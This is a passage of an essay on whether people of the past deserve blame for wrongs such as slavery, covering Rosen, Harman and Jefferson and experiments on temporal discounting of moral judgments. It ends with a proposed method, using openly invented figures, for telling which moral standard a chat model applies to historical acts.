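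Others reject the excuse. According to *Does moral ignorance excuse?* (Levy, 2024), the debate about blaming people of the past has focused on whether they were really ignorant and, if so, whether the ignorance was their own fault. Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that it often was their fault. She uses the term "affected ignorance" for not knowing something because one doesn't want to know it. Free Greeks, for example, lived comfortably on the work of slaves and so had good reason not to examine slavery closely. A whole class of people can avoid knowing something, just as one person can, and may not notice that they are doing it.

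But a motive for looking away does not prove that anyone did so. Moody-Adams's argument is most convincing where people had heard an objection and avoided thinking about it, whereas Rosen stipulates in his example that nobody in Sumer had raised one. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what ancient slaveholders were like, and the slaves, who might have settled it, left almost no testimony. Botting (2015), in *Inabilites, Excuses and Exemptions*, thinks the dispute is misplaced, and denies that a slave-owner's responsibility for slavery depends on whether his ignorance was his own fault.

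Elizabeth Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) also rejects Rosen's starting point. Harman compares the slaveholder with Anne, who stirs cyanide into Bill's coffee believing it is sugar. Anne is not to blame. Rosen would say her ignorance excuses her, but Harman points out that nothing Anne knows about what she is doing could make her blameworthy. The slaveholder knows he is enslaving someone, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy, whether or not he knows it is wrong.

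Harman suggests building on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's idea that people deserve blame when they act out of too little concern for what matters morally. A man who knows what slavery does to people and sees nothing wrong with it doesn't care about them enough. Harman accepts that he may have been unlucky to grow up in a place that made him this way, but she still blames him.

Harman doesn't claim to have proved her view. Her main evidence is that Rosen's rule would excuse people whom most of us blame, such as a man raised in a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about his loyalties and believes he owes outsiders nothing. The example is strong against Rosen but weaker against Fricker, because the killer knows other people disagree with him. Fricker could say that his position did not prevent him from seeing the truth, although she leaves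 open what to say about a boy raised among street gangs.

### Jefferson, who did know

Rosen himself remarks that "the average Sumerian lord is not Thomas Jefferson". In his 1776 draft of the Declaration of Independence, Jefferson accused George III of waging "cruel war against human nature itself" through the slave trade, but Congress removed the passage. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the 1780s, he called the relation of master and slave a despotism. He wrote of possible divine punishment for slavery, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just."

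In 1814 Edward Coles, a young Virginian who had inherited slaves, asked Thomas Jefferson to speak up for emancipation. Jefferson agreed that slavery was unjust, but said the work was for the young and advised Coles to stay in Virginia and look after his slaves. Coles freed them in 1819 on the way to Illinois. Jefferson owned more than six hundred people during his life and formally freed seven, two while he was alive and five in his will.

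Jefferson condemned slavery himself, so we can reject the excuse of ignorance in his case without applying a later standard. He resembles Fricker's schoolmaster who saw that caning was brutal and carried on. Jorati (2024) describes other eighteenth-century opponents of slavery, who argued from natural law, Christian theology, economics and common sense, and who also set out to refute the claim that Black people were inferior. Even if Jefferson had never written against slavery, he could hardly have claimed, given his library, that he didn't know the case against it.

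Doubt is a poor excuse, though Jefferson's defenders might say he was unsure rather than convinced. In the *Notes* he called the idea that Black people were inferior in body and mind only a suspicion. In another of Harman's examples, Alice thinks it equally likely that her spoon holds sugar or cyanide, and stirs it into Bob's coffee anyway. She is plainly to blame, and Rosen agrees. Jefferson's suspicion is also a good candidate for affected ignorance. In the same book he dismissed Phillis Wheatley's poems, which were obvious evidence against it, as beneath criticism, and he had a great deal to lose by admiring them.

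Another possible defence is that he knew slavery was wrong but misjudged how much that mattered. In an 1820 letter he wrote that justice was in one scale and self-preservation in the other. Rosen's notes include a similar but much pettier case, in which a woman takes a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it and doesn't care. Rosen suggests that she too is ignorant, since she doesn't know how much other people's rights count, and that she may not be to blame for this. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen tentatively extends his rule to this kind of ignorance.

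If Rosen is right, Jefferson has an excuse, but so do most people who deliberately do wrong in any century, including a taxi thief in modern New York. The excuse therefore has nothing to do with the standards of Jefferson's time. Rosen also admits in the earlier notes that he asserted the last step without arguing for it.

Temporal Moral Relativism oddly implies that if the dominant standards of free Virginians permitted slavery, Jefferson did nothing wrong by owning slaves but was mistaken when he wrote that slavery was unjust. His claim would have become true only later, when enough people agreed with him. Few of his admirers would want to defend him in a way that makes his criticism of slavery a mistake.

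Taken strictly, Williams's test would rule out judging Jefferson, since nobody today could live as a Virginia planter. But Williams was thinking of people much more distant from us than Jefferson, whose words about equality Americans still quote in political arguments. Even if the test did apply to Jefferson, Williams would let us call slaveholding Virginia unjust.

Harman would blame both Jefferson and the Sumerian lord, because each knew that he was enslaving people. But she also thinks that believing something is wrong, for the right reasons, is a way of caring about it. Jefferson may therefore have shown more concern for enslaved people than a neighbour who never thought about them. Under Rosen's rule, however, the neighbour is blameless if his ignorance was innocent, and Jefferson is to blame for doing what he knew was wrong.

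Americans twice elected Jefferson president although everyone knew he owned slaves, so their ideal of a statesman evidently tolerated it. But many people admire him as a champion of liberty, and owning slaves undermines him in that role, much as cheating on taxes would undermine a campaigner for economic justice. Some of his contemporaries saw the conflict, including Samuel Johnson, who asked in 1775 why the loudest yelps for liberty came from slave-drivers.

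Jefferson has better defences than ignorance. He was heavily in debt, and a Virginia law of 1806 required newly freed people to leave the state within a year. These facts may reduce the blame, as the schoolmaster's fear for his job does, because they limited what he could do without great hardship. They do less to explain his conduct in the twenty-four years before 1806, when Virginia law allowed owners to free their slaves without sending them away.

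People also defend Jefferson by asking whether we would have done any better. Bierson takes the question seriously but thinks people usually draw the wrong conclusion from it. If I would probably have kept slaves in Jefferson's place, that is a reason to think worse of myself, and it doesn't make him any better.

### Reading "wrong, but less blameworthy"

Someone can use present standards to judge both that an old act was wrong and that the person who did it deserves less blame than he would today. The act was wrong because of what it did to its victims, and the blame is less because of what the person could have known or done. We make the same two judgements about people alive now. When we call the careful walker a trespasser but excuse him, we aren't seeking a compromise between the landowner's morality and the walker's.

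The remark "it was wrong by our standards and acceptable by theirs" does mix standards. It may describe both periods accurately, but it leaves out what the speaker thinks of the act. "It was only slightly wrong back then" instead implies that the act itself was less serious, which Blame Relativism does not support.

Archer and Matheson mention a different view: if a teacher could not have known better, hitting his pupils was bad but not wrong, because nobody could reasonably expect him to stop. On that view, his conduct can't be "wrong but blameless". But the view still separates what happened to the pupils from what the teacher deserves, and it doesn't change the judgment of Jefferson, who did know better.

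A consistent verdict can still be false. "Wrong, but less blameworthy" is reasonable for the schoolmaster who had never heard anyone object to caning, and perhaps for a small Virginia farmer who had heard only defences of slavery. Anyone who says it of Jefferson needs a reason other than ignorance. His debts might be one, but Edward Coles left his home in Virginia to free his slaves, which makes it harder to say that Jefferson had no choice.

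## How people judge past wrongdoers in experiments

Harman argued against Rosen partly by pointing out that most of us do blame the Mafia killer. Rosen and Fricker likewise expected readers to share their reactions to the ancient slaveholder and the schoolmaster. Psychologists have put similar questions to people who have no theory to defend. Participants have usually judged a wrong more mildly when it happened longer ago. But few of the experiments ask about wrongs beyond living memory, and it is often unclear whether the milder judgment was of the act or of the person who did it.

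### From today back to the Middle Ages

The experiments closest to the pupil's question about Washington appear in *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments*. The title borrows "temporal discounting" from economics, where it means valuing a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. In two experiments, participants judged wrongful acts dated from medieval times to the present day. The researchers wanted to know how much people blamed the wrongdoer and whether they thought their own moral standards applied to the case.

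In the first experiment, the older the act, the less people blamed the person who did it, and the less likely they were to say that their own standards applied. The decline was smaller for very harmful acts such as sexual assault.

People can blame a past wrongdoer less and still think the act just as wrong, which is Fricker's view of the caning schoolmaster. A participant who says that her standards don't apply to the Middle Ages seems to go further, towards the Temporal Moral Relativism that Archer and Matheson reject, but she may only mean that it would be unfair to blame a medieval person for not meeting those standards.

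The second experiment found the same pattern and examined whether the excuse from ignorance explained it. Participants' beliefs about what someone in the past could have known helped to explain how much they blamed him and whether they applied their own standards. These effects also depended on how harmful the act was. People therefore seem to reason somewhat as Rosen and Fricker do.

*The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments*, a preprint, reports that people's beliefs about what a wrongdoer knew "partially explain[]" whether they apply their current standards. Leniency toward old wrongs might account for some of the rest. Blame could also influence belief, because someone who already feels that a medieval baron deserves no blame may conclude that he couldn't have known better.

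The result for very harmful acts has two possible explanations. People may think that serious harm is equally bad in every century, or they may think that anybody in any century could see that sexual assault is wrong, so ignorance is no excuse. These explanations lead to different predictions about slavery. If the first is right, people should judge Washington nearly as harshly as an enslaver today, because slavery is extremely harmful. If the second is right, they should judge him less harshly if they believe, as many do, that nobody in his time knew better.

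### Seven societies

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that people distinguish moral rules from conventions. A rule about school uniforms holds only where a school has adopted it, and the head teacher can abolish it. But in his account, people who think it wrong to hurt or cheat someone think it wrong everywhere and always, whatever authorities say.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, expected the opposite on evolutionary grounds. Condemning people takes time and can make enemies, but it may deter others from harming you, and it shows your neighbours that you are a good person to cooperate with. Condemning a stranger who died long ago brings little of either benefit. If moral feeling evolved to serve these purposes, it should be weaker for remote wrongs, though it needn't vanish.

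The researchers interviewed 237 adults. Five of the groups came from small-scale societies: the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, Yasawan villagers in Fiji, the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. The others were villagers from Storozhnitsa in western Ukraine and city dwellers in California. An interviewer read each person seven short stories in the local language. In these a man:

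- steals a stranger's money
- beats his wife without provocation
- injures a friend who had hurt him by accident
- cheats a stranger in a market
- spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief
- bribes a witness, so that an innocent person is punished
- rapes a woman he doesn't know

After each story, participants rated what the man did on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it three more times, supposing first that a local authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened far away in another society. The analysis covered only acts the participant had first rated bad or extremely bad, about 95 per cent of them.

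In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had a clear effect in four of the societies. The changes were mostly modest. According to UCLA Health's *Moral judgments soften with time and distance, UCLA-led study shows*, many participants moved from "extremely bad" to "bad", and some went as far as "neither good nor bad". Participants still generally condemned the acts.

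The societies differed in how much they softened their judgments. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings most and the Yasawans least, with the Californians in between. Softening with time may be common to all these groups, but they differed in which wrongs they excused with distance. Among the Shuar and the Ukrainians, cheating a stranger in the market was one of the acts whose ratings changed least, but among the Californians, Yasawans and Tsimane' it was one of those that changed most.

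The design may have exaggerated the effect. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could only repeat that rating or give a milder one. Hearing the same story again with one detail changed may also suggest that the detail should matter. But neither problem explains why the Ukrainians changed their ratings so much more than the Yasawans.

When asked how bad it was to beat one's wife long ago, some participants may have reported how people at the time saw it instead of giving their own judgement. Fessler and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out but think it unlikely, for two reasons. People tend to romanticise the past, so participants who imagined earlier generations' views should have given harsher ratings. Any softening should also have been about equal across all seven acts, but the ratings for some acts changed far more than others.

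The second reason is weak, because someone can easily believe that our ancestors were strict about theft and relaxed about wife-beating. A participant who reported those ancestors' views would then soften some ratings and leave others unchanged, as participants did. The first reason depends on which past people romanticise, and research on moral nostalgia bears on that question.

### Tomorrow, next year and yesterday

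Another line of research, construal level theory, predicts that distance makes people harsher. It holds that we picture remote events more abstractly than near ones. Since moral principles are abstract, we would apply them more readily to remote events and make fewer allowances for the circumstances.

Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope tested how distance in time affects moral judgment in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (2008). In one of their stories, someone cleans the house with an old Israeli flag. According to *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, participants tended to describe such an act as desecrating a national symbol when it was distant in time, rather than in concrete terms such as cutting a flag into rags. Participants also judged distant transgressions more severely.

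The distant acts in these experiments lay in the future, so the results may not contradict the seven-society study, though they appear to. When people excuse Washington, much of what they have in mind is that he did not know any better or that his society had different values. Neither excuse applies to a person acting next year, so the experiments leave them out. Fessler and colleagues also report that the finding failed to replicate among university students in the United States and in Serbia.

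In seven studies reported in *When the future feels worse than the past*, Eugene Caruso (2010) found that participants judged bad deeds more harshly if they were still to come than if they had already happened. This conflicts with his starting premise that an act that was unethical yesterday should be just as unethical tomorrow. He attributes the difference to people's stronger feelings about future events than about past ones, which he says guide their moral judgements.

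Later experiments found the same asymmetry in other judgements. Burns, Caruso and Bartels found that people think a future act is more intentional than the same act in the past, partly because they react to it more emotionally, and that how intentional they think it is predicts how willing they are to punish it. Across four studies with 915 participants, *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions* (Sjåstad and Baumeister, 2019) found that people thought they themselves deserved more blame and punishment for future misdeeds than for past ones, and more credit for future good deeds than for past ones.

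None of this involves a change in moral standards, since the same norms apply yesterday and tomorrow. It does suggest a reason for leniency toward old wrongs that doesn't depend on ignorance or history. People may simply feel less strongly about an act that is finished, such as a slave sale in 1760.

| | Times compared | What people judged | Which they judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* | Dates from today back to medieval times | Blame, and whether their own standards applied | Recent acts |
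| Fessler and colleagues | The present and an undated "long ago" | How bad the act was | Present acts |
| Eyal, Liberman and Trope | The near and the distant future | How wrong the act was | Acts in the distant future |
| Caruso | The past and the future | How unethical the act was | Future acts |

### Old tweets and old atrocities

Time can also soften judgements because people change as they get older. *A Tale of Two Tweets* (Dawson, Williams and Wilson, 2023) reports three experiments, with 2,296 participants, about a public figure who had once posted racist statements. Participants judged the figure less harshly when more time had passed since the posts, and when the figure had been younger when writing them. Both results make sense if participants thought the person might have grown out of it. That excuse applies only to someone who has lived on after the act, so it might soften judgements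 of Washington in 1799 for what he did in 1760, but it doesn't become stronger with each century since his death.

Liberals were less willing to allow for redemption after anti-Black tweets, and conservatives after anti-White ones. These political differences even affected how long ago the tweet seemed to have been posted. People who want to condemn something can apparently make it feel recent, and the reverse is presumably true of people who want to forgive it.

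Something similar happens with real historical crimes. *Close or Distant Past?* describes an earlier study in which Germans who perceived the Holocaust as more remote felt less collective guilt, and were then less willing to make amends. Members of a group that did wrong also expect more forgiveness when the wrong seems distant. A German can feel less collective guilt and still condemn the murderers as strongly as before. But people with a stake in the matter can defend themselves by saying that it happened long ago.

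### The belief that people used to be better

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that when asked about morality in general, people consistently think others today are less kind, honest and good than people used to be. The paper quotes the Roman historian Livy, who complained two thousand years ago that his fellow citizens' morals had collapsed. If people excuse past wrongdoers because they think earlier generations knew less about right and wrong, we might instead expect them to think those generations were morally worse than ours.

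Mastroianni and Gilbert call the belief that people have become less kind and honest an illusion, based on repeated surveys. If the decline were real, participants in each new survey should rate their contemporaries lower than earlier participants rated theirs. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that such ratings have stayed fairly stable, and that experiments suggest cooperation between strangers in the United States has increased. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) independently repeated one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies and found that all the main findings held up.

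The surveys can't rule out every kind of moral change. People rate their neighbours by their standards at the time, so the ratings would stay flat if conduct and expectations rose together. The surveys also cover everyday decency over decades rather than centuries, so they provide little evidence about the kind of moral change that ended legal slavery.

Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion of moral decline to two biases. People pay more attention to bad news than to good, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the past seems kinder than the present. If this explanation is right, the illusion should be weaker for times people can't remember, and they found that it was weaker for the years before participants were born.

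That detail weakens Fessler and colleagues' argument from nostalgia. People may romanticise the world of their childhood without thinking highly of the distant past. If so, a participant who was only reporting how people thought "long ago" could well have given a milder rating. The illusion can also be reduced, as Yakura and colleagues did in a trial by having people interact with a model trained on text from before 1930.

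### Comparing a model with people

A researcher could give a chat model the same acts at the same range of dates and see whether its verdicts change as people's do. If they did, the model would blame a medieval thief less than a modern one, show a smaller difference for rape, and be more lenient towards people it judged could not have known better. A model that gave the same ratings for every date would be stricter than the typical participant in any of the seven societies. Even a close match wouldn't show that the model understood moral change, since it might have picked up the milder tone people use when writing about old wrongs.

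It also matters which people a model matches, because its judgments might be very close to those of Californians but very different from those of Ukrainian villagers. The seven-society study has an unusually varied sample, but most of its groups had only about thirty members, and the groups differed too much for an average to represent them all. Many of the experiments on near and distant events used university students.

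Most of the cases were also invented, and the wrongdoers in them, unlike Washington, had no names, achievements or admirers. The experiments on tweets suggest that political loyalties would affect how people judge him. If a model judged Washington more leniently than an anonymous planter, a researcher would need human answers about both men to know whether that was unusual.

Participants may also have had false beliefs about the period. Fessler and colleagues told theirs nothing about the norms of "long ago", and those who judged medieval acts had to rely heavily on their own ideas of the Middle Ages. Medieval law punished rape, for example, but generally did not recognise rape within marriage, and few people without historical training would know this. Someone who believes that nobody objected to slavery before 1800 will excuse Washington on false grounds, because George Mason objected to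 it in a letter of 1765. A chat model's training text probably included that letter, so the model should sometimes disagree with the participants. A researcher who scored it only on how closely it matched them would count those disagreements as errors.

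## How to tell which standard a model is using

A chat model may say that a Virginia planter did wrong to buy slaves, but judge him less severely than it would someone who bought slaves today. It might be softening the verdict because the act is old, or because it gives some weight to what Virginians thought at the time. The answer alone won't show which, so a researcher has to ask about other acts for which the two explanations predict different verdicts.

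The test set out here is this reference's own reconstruction, and its worked example uses invented numbers.

### Four rules and three acts

Let N be the share of people who condemn an act today, P the share who condemned it at the time, and V the severity of the model's verdict. All three run from 0 to 1. A model might follow any of these rules:

- Present standard: V = N
- Period standard: V = P
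- Leniency for age: V = N minus 0.1 for each century since the act, but never below 0
- Blend: V = wN + (1 − w)P, where w is the weight on today's opinion

Three acts in Virginia in 1776 serve as examples. A planter buys a slave, which most free Virginians accepted and nearly everyone now condemns. A white woman marries a Black man, which Virginia had outlawed since 1691 and few people now object to. A man kills a traveller for his money, which people condemned then as they do now. The blend in the table uses w = 0.7.

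| | N | P | Present standard | Period standard | Leniency for age | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a slave | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Marrying across races | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Killing for money | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Leniency subtracts 0.25 from each present-day figure, except that the figure for the marriage stops at 0. For the slave purchase, leniency gives 0.70 and the blend gives 0.725, a difference too small to detect in practice. If w were two-thirds, both would give 0.70. A researcher who asks only about slavery therefore cannot tell the two apart, however many questions they ask.

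The marriage distinguishes blending from leniency. A model that blends the two standards partly condemns the couple because their neighbours did, whereas leniency can never make a verdict harsher. The killing also distinguishes them, because leniency softens the verdict on the killer even though nobody in 1776 approved of him, while blending leaves it unchanged when the past and present standards agree.

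Slavery is a poor test for telling a blend from leniency. The blend can be written as V = N − (1 − w)(N − P), so the amount it subtracts depends on how far opinion has moved, while the amount leniency subtracts depends on how many years have passed. With slavery, opinion has moved a long way and many years have passed, so a large reduction could come from either.

An adjustable weight also makes the blend too easy to fit, since some value of w will produce any verdict between P and N. The remedy is to work out w from one act and use it to predict another. If a model scores the slave purchase at 0.70, w must be (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or two-thirds, and the marriage should then score 0.35. If the model sees nothing wrong with the marriage, it isn't blending. A researcher can also move the killing from 1776 to 1976 and change nothing else. Leniency would then raise the verdict from 0.73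 to 0.93, and none of the other rules would alter it. (A flat rate per century is a simplification, since people's own leniency towards old wrongs shrinks when the harm is grave.)

The weakest assumption is that severity and shares of opinion belong on the same scale. Nearly everyone condemns jumping a queue, but only mildly, so a model that gave it 0.2 would still be consistent with today's norms. One solution is to ask the same question many times and let V be the share of answers that condemn the act. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured models' choices in moral dilemmas in a similar way, collecting sixty answers to each. But a model that always sides with the majority will condemn the slave purchase 100 times out of 100, not 95. Which acts a model judges more leniently or more harshly matters much more than the exact decimals.

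### Where the figures for past opinion come from

For recent decades, P can come from polls. One of the longest series covers marriages between Black and white people. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4 per cent of Americans approved in 1958, when the company first asked, and 94 per cent approved in its latest poll, in July 2021. If everyone who did not approve counts as condemning, P for a marriage in 1958 is 0.96 and N is 0.06. Both are upper limits, because some people had no opinion.

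By these figures, the present standard gives 0.06, the period standard 0.96, and the same blend as before 0.33. Leniency gives 0, which no experiment could distinguish from 0.06. Polls are therefore good for detecting the influence of past norms, but they don't go back far enough to show much about whether a model judges older cases more leniently.

Polls show that the standards of a time depend on whose views are counted. In 1968, Gallup found that only 20 per cent of Americans approved of interracial marriage, but approval was 17 per cent among white adults and 56 per cent among others. A model that condemned an interracial couple from 1968 "by the standards of the time" would be using the standards of white Americans.

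Measures of today's opinion also vary between polls and over time. In a 2018 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, cited by the website Loving Day, 17 per cent called interracial marriage "morally wrong", more than Gallup's approval figures from before and after that year would suggest. N can also fall. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996, according to Fortune (2026), to a peak in 2022 and 2023, then dropped six points to about 65 per cent in May 2026, according to FOX6's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). A model's training text stops at some earlier date, so the fairest N is one from around that date.

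Gallup's polls begin in 1935, so Yakura and colleagues had to use later polls as a stand-in when they checked the moral views of a model trained on text from before 1930. To estimate P for 1776, a researcher must rely on laws, sermons, court records, newspapers and letters, all of which need careful reading. A law shows what legislators condemned, which may not be what their neighbours condemned. When the Supreme Court struck down the bans on interracial marriage in 1967, the great majority of Americans still disapproved of such marriages. If a preacher attacked gambling every month, his sermons are good evidence that he condemned it, but also some evidence that his congregation did not.

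All these sources overrepresent people who could write and whose papers survive. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, calls the written record a biased sample of past behaviour, and the bias carries over to any model or word statistics derived from it. This bias can change a test's result. The invented P of 0.20 for the slave purchase covers only free Virginians. If two in five Virginians were enslaved and all of them condemned the purchase, P rises to 0.52 and the blend's verdict rises from 0.725 to about 0.82. A careful researcher would give a range for P and report which conclusions hold across the whole range.

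### What can distort the result

Famous names are a problem because models have read so much about them. A model's verdict on Washington may repeat a biographer's compromise instead of following any rule. Well-known test cases have the same problem. GPT-3.5, an early chat model, gave ratings of 464 moral scenarios that had a 0.95 correlation with human ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes how to test such a match by changing a few words so that the scenario means something different, then checking whether the models' ratings move as far as people's do. A historical version might have an unnamed planter buy a woman either "to reunite her with her husband" or "to part her from her husband". A model that gives both the same score is probably responding to the words "planter" and "buy".

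Many questions also mix wrongness with blame. "How bad was it of him to own slaves?" asks about both but allows only one answer. Suppose a model would put the wrongness at 0.95 and, because the man grew up among slaveholders, the blame at 0.45. If it averages the two, it answers 0.70, the same as the figure for leniency, although the age of the act played no part. Asking about the act and the man separately avoids this confusion, but the layout has to stay the same each time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shifted blame when researchers changed a story's point of view or asked for the explanation before the verdict, without adding any moral evidence.

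The word "bad" is also ambiguous, because it can mean unwise, rude or ugly. Delphi, a system trained in 2021 to judge short descriptions of everyday conduct, answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Talat, Blix and colleagues pointed out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that this is a matter of health, not morals. Newer models can tell the difference when asked. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), all fourteen models were shown some examples and then asked whether a case concerned morals, prudence, etiquette, beauty or knowledge. They answered correctly for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, against 20 per cent by chance. But the components inside them that produced a good-or-bad answer treated all five alike. A model might therefore call the marriage of 1776 bad because the couple risked punishment. A researcher would mistake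 this for a period-standard judgement, so "morally wrong" is a safer phrase to use.

The wording of a question can also imply a moral judgement. "Murder" and "robbery" imply that an act was wrong, and "enslaver" implies more disapproval than "slave owner". To avoid this, Yakura and colleagues turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences without moral vocabulary. A 1969 question about whether sex before marriage is wrong became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is", and the model had to supply the judgement. Neutral wording can still be misread. Their historical model took "to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth, so they changed it to "deliberately end a pregnancy".

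A model may also favour the word "yes", or whichever option comes first. A bias towards "yes" will lead it to condemn the planter when the question is "Was it wrong?" and excuse him when it is "Was it acceptable?" *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's stance from the effects of an option's position and of the answer word itself. Sauter and Schirmer reduced the problem by averaging over three forms of each question and both orders of the answers.

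Refusals may be the most misleading of all, because many scoring schemes would put them in the middle of the scale. A model might follow the present standard perfectly but decline to take sides half the time on anything contested. If a researcher counts each refusal as 0.5, the slave purchase averages 0.725, the marriage 0.275 and the killing, on which the model always answers, 0.98. A blend with w = 0.7 gives similar averages of 0.725, 0.32 and 0.98. The researcher would report that the model gives weight to eighteenth-century opinion, when in fact it applied only the present standard and sometimes declined to answer.

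Current models could easily decline to take a position on a historical act. When Yakura and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to complete their sentences, 94 of 300 answers commented on the question without taking a position. They then restricted the model to two options, which suited their experiment. In a test of standards, though, a forced choice hides whether the model would have taken a position without it. Recording refusals as a separate category, and reporting how often they occur for each act, keeps that information. Refusals will probably be more common for some acts than for others, because OpenAI tells its models to be firm about human rights violations and reserved about much else.

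### What a verdict cannot show

A model that avoids all these traps and scores 0.95, 0.05 and 0.98 is following the present standard, but it may only be repeating the current consensus.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025 and found that all but one tested verdicts. Three-quarters compared the verdicts with some reference answer, often the opinions of paid online workers. About half asked models for justifications, but none checked whether the justification had produced the verdict. Only 13 examined whether a model could adopt a different moral outlook on request, which it would have to do to judge by the standards of 1776.

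Snoswell and colleagues think that reference answers are the wrong target for most moral questions, because reasonable people disagree and there is no neutral way to add up their opinions. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. N and P are added-up opinions of the kind they distrust, but the test with the four rules uses them only to identify which opinions a model follows and doesn't reward agreement with either.

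A model that agrees with people about one case may not change its verdict as they do when the circumstances change. Sauter and Schirmer compared models with 132 people on twenty dilemmas, then varied the circumstances, for example by making the victim a relative. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes followed the changes in people's verdicts more closely than GPT-4o mini did in two of the three kinds of variation. The survey was small and none of the variations concerned time, but it suggests that a model could match today's verdict on slavery without matching how people's verdicts change with the date.

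Talat and colleagues objected to the way Delphi averaged moral judgements. Delphi's developers collected three judgements per example from online workers and used the majority view as the correct answer. They described the result as a model of what people happen to think. Talat and colleagues replied that a system which answers "It's bad" is telling people what to do, and that it implicitly treats the average opinion as the right one. They compared this with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Those guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but there is no similar way to check a moral judgement, and majorities have supported slavery and the persecution of gay people.

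Moral change, on their account, comes from people who dissent and argue, and averaging removes them from the record. In 1958, according to Gallup, 4 per cent of Americans approved of interracial marriage. If someone had built Delphi that year by asking three random Americans about each interracial marriage, at least two of the three would have approved in only about half of one per cent of cases. By 1968, when approval had reached 20 per cent, the figure would still have been only about 10 per cent. A model trained on these labels could have described the consensus of its day very well, with little trace of the opinion that was about to replace it.

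The criticism fits Delphi better than it fits a current chat model, which was trained on the arguments as well as the majority's conclusion. Post-training might still push such a model towards the answer most raters prefer. A researcher can test whether the model can still describe the disagreement, but not by asking it for more verdicts.

### A ladder of harder questions

The easiest further test is to ask the model what people in Virginia thought of such a marriage in 1776, and which people held each view, without asking for a verdict. Past norms are matters of fact, so answers can be right or wrong, but marking them can be difficult. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three experts judged whether passages written by models could plausibly have come from 1914. They agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, a score of 0.554 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1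 is perfect agreement, and they often had to look things up. Questions about 1968 are easier to mark, because a good answer would be close to 20 per cent and would mention the gulf between white and other Americans.

A model might be able to recite the norm but not apply it, so the next test uses a case that no textbook discusses. Suppose a tailor in Williamsburg knowingly makes the wedding coat for the forbidden marriage. A model that grasps the norm should predict that the neighbours would think worse of him, though less so than of the couple, and that they would excuse him if he hadn't known what the coat was for. There is some reason to doubt that models can do this. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models did better than untrained people on standard moral stories, but several did worse when the researchers used new cases and buried the important facts among irrelevant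 ones. Old letters and court records look much more like those new cases than like the standard stories.

Dating a change in opinion and identifying who dissented beforehand is even harder. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more Americans disapproved of interracial marriage than approved until 1983, and that approval did not pass half until 1997. A model that answers "1967", the year of the Supreme Court's decision, has given the date the law changed instead. It should also be able to name people who dissented before opinion changed, such as George Mason on slavery, without inventing any to make the period look better.

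A great many Americans must have changed their minds about interracial marriage, because deaths can't explain the rise in approval in Gallup's figures by age. In 1991, 64 per cent of Americans under thirty approved, as did 56 per cent of those between thirty and forty-nine. Thirty years later these same generations made up most of the over-fifties, and 91 per cent of the over-fifties approved. A model that explains the change by saying that older, prejudiced people died and younger, tolerant ones replaced them is repeating a familiar story about moral change that the evidence contradicts.

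The reasons a model gives for a verdict also need checking, since it can add a plausible reason to a verdict it reached some other way. Haas, Bridgers and Manzin call this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate reasoning without understanding. If a model excuses a planter because he had never heard slavery criticised, the researcher can add that a neighbour had sent him a letter against it. The model should then blame him more, and if it doesn't, its verdict did not depend on the excuse. For longer explanations, the *MoReBench* benchmark (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) assesses how a model reasons as well as what it concludes. Models may not do well, since Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe the recent findings on their moral reasoning as broadly pessimistic.

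The hardest test is whether a model can accept that today's consensus may be mistaken. Talat and colleagues think future generations will probably see our judgements much as we see those of the past. Asking a model what people will condemn in two hundred years reveals little, because factory farming and the treatment of the climate are already standard answers. A model also shouldn't conclude from history that every moral judgement is equally doubtful, and it should be surer about killing travellers than about eating meat.

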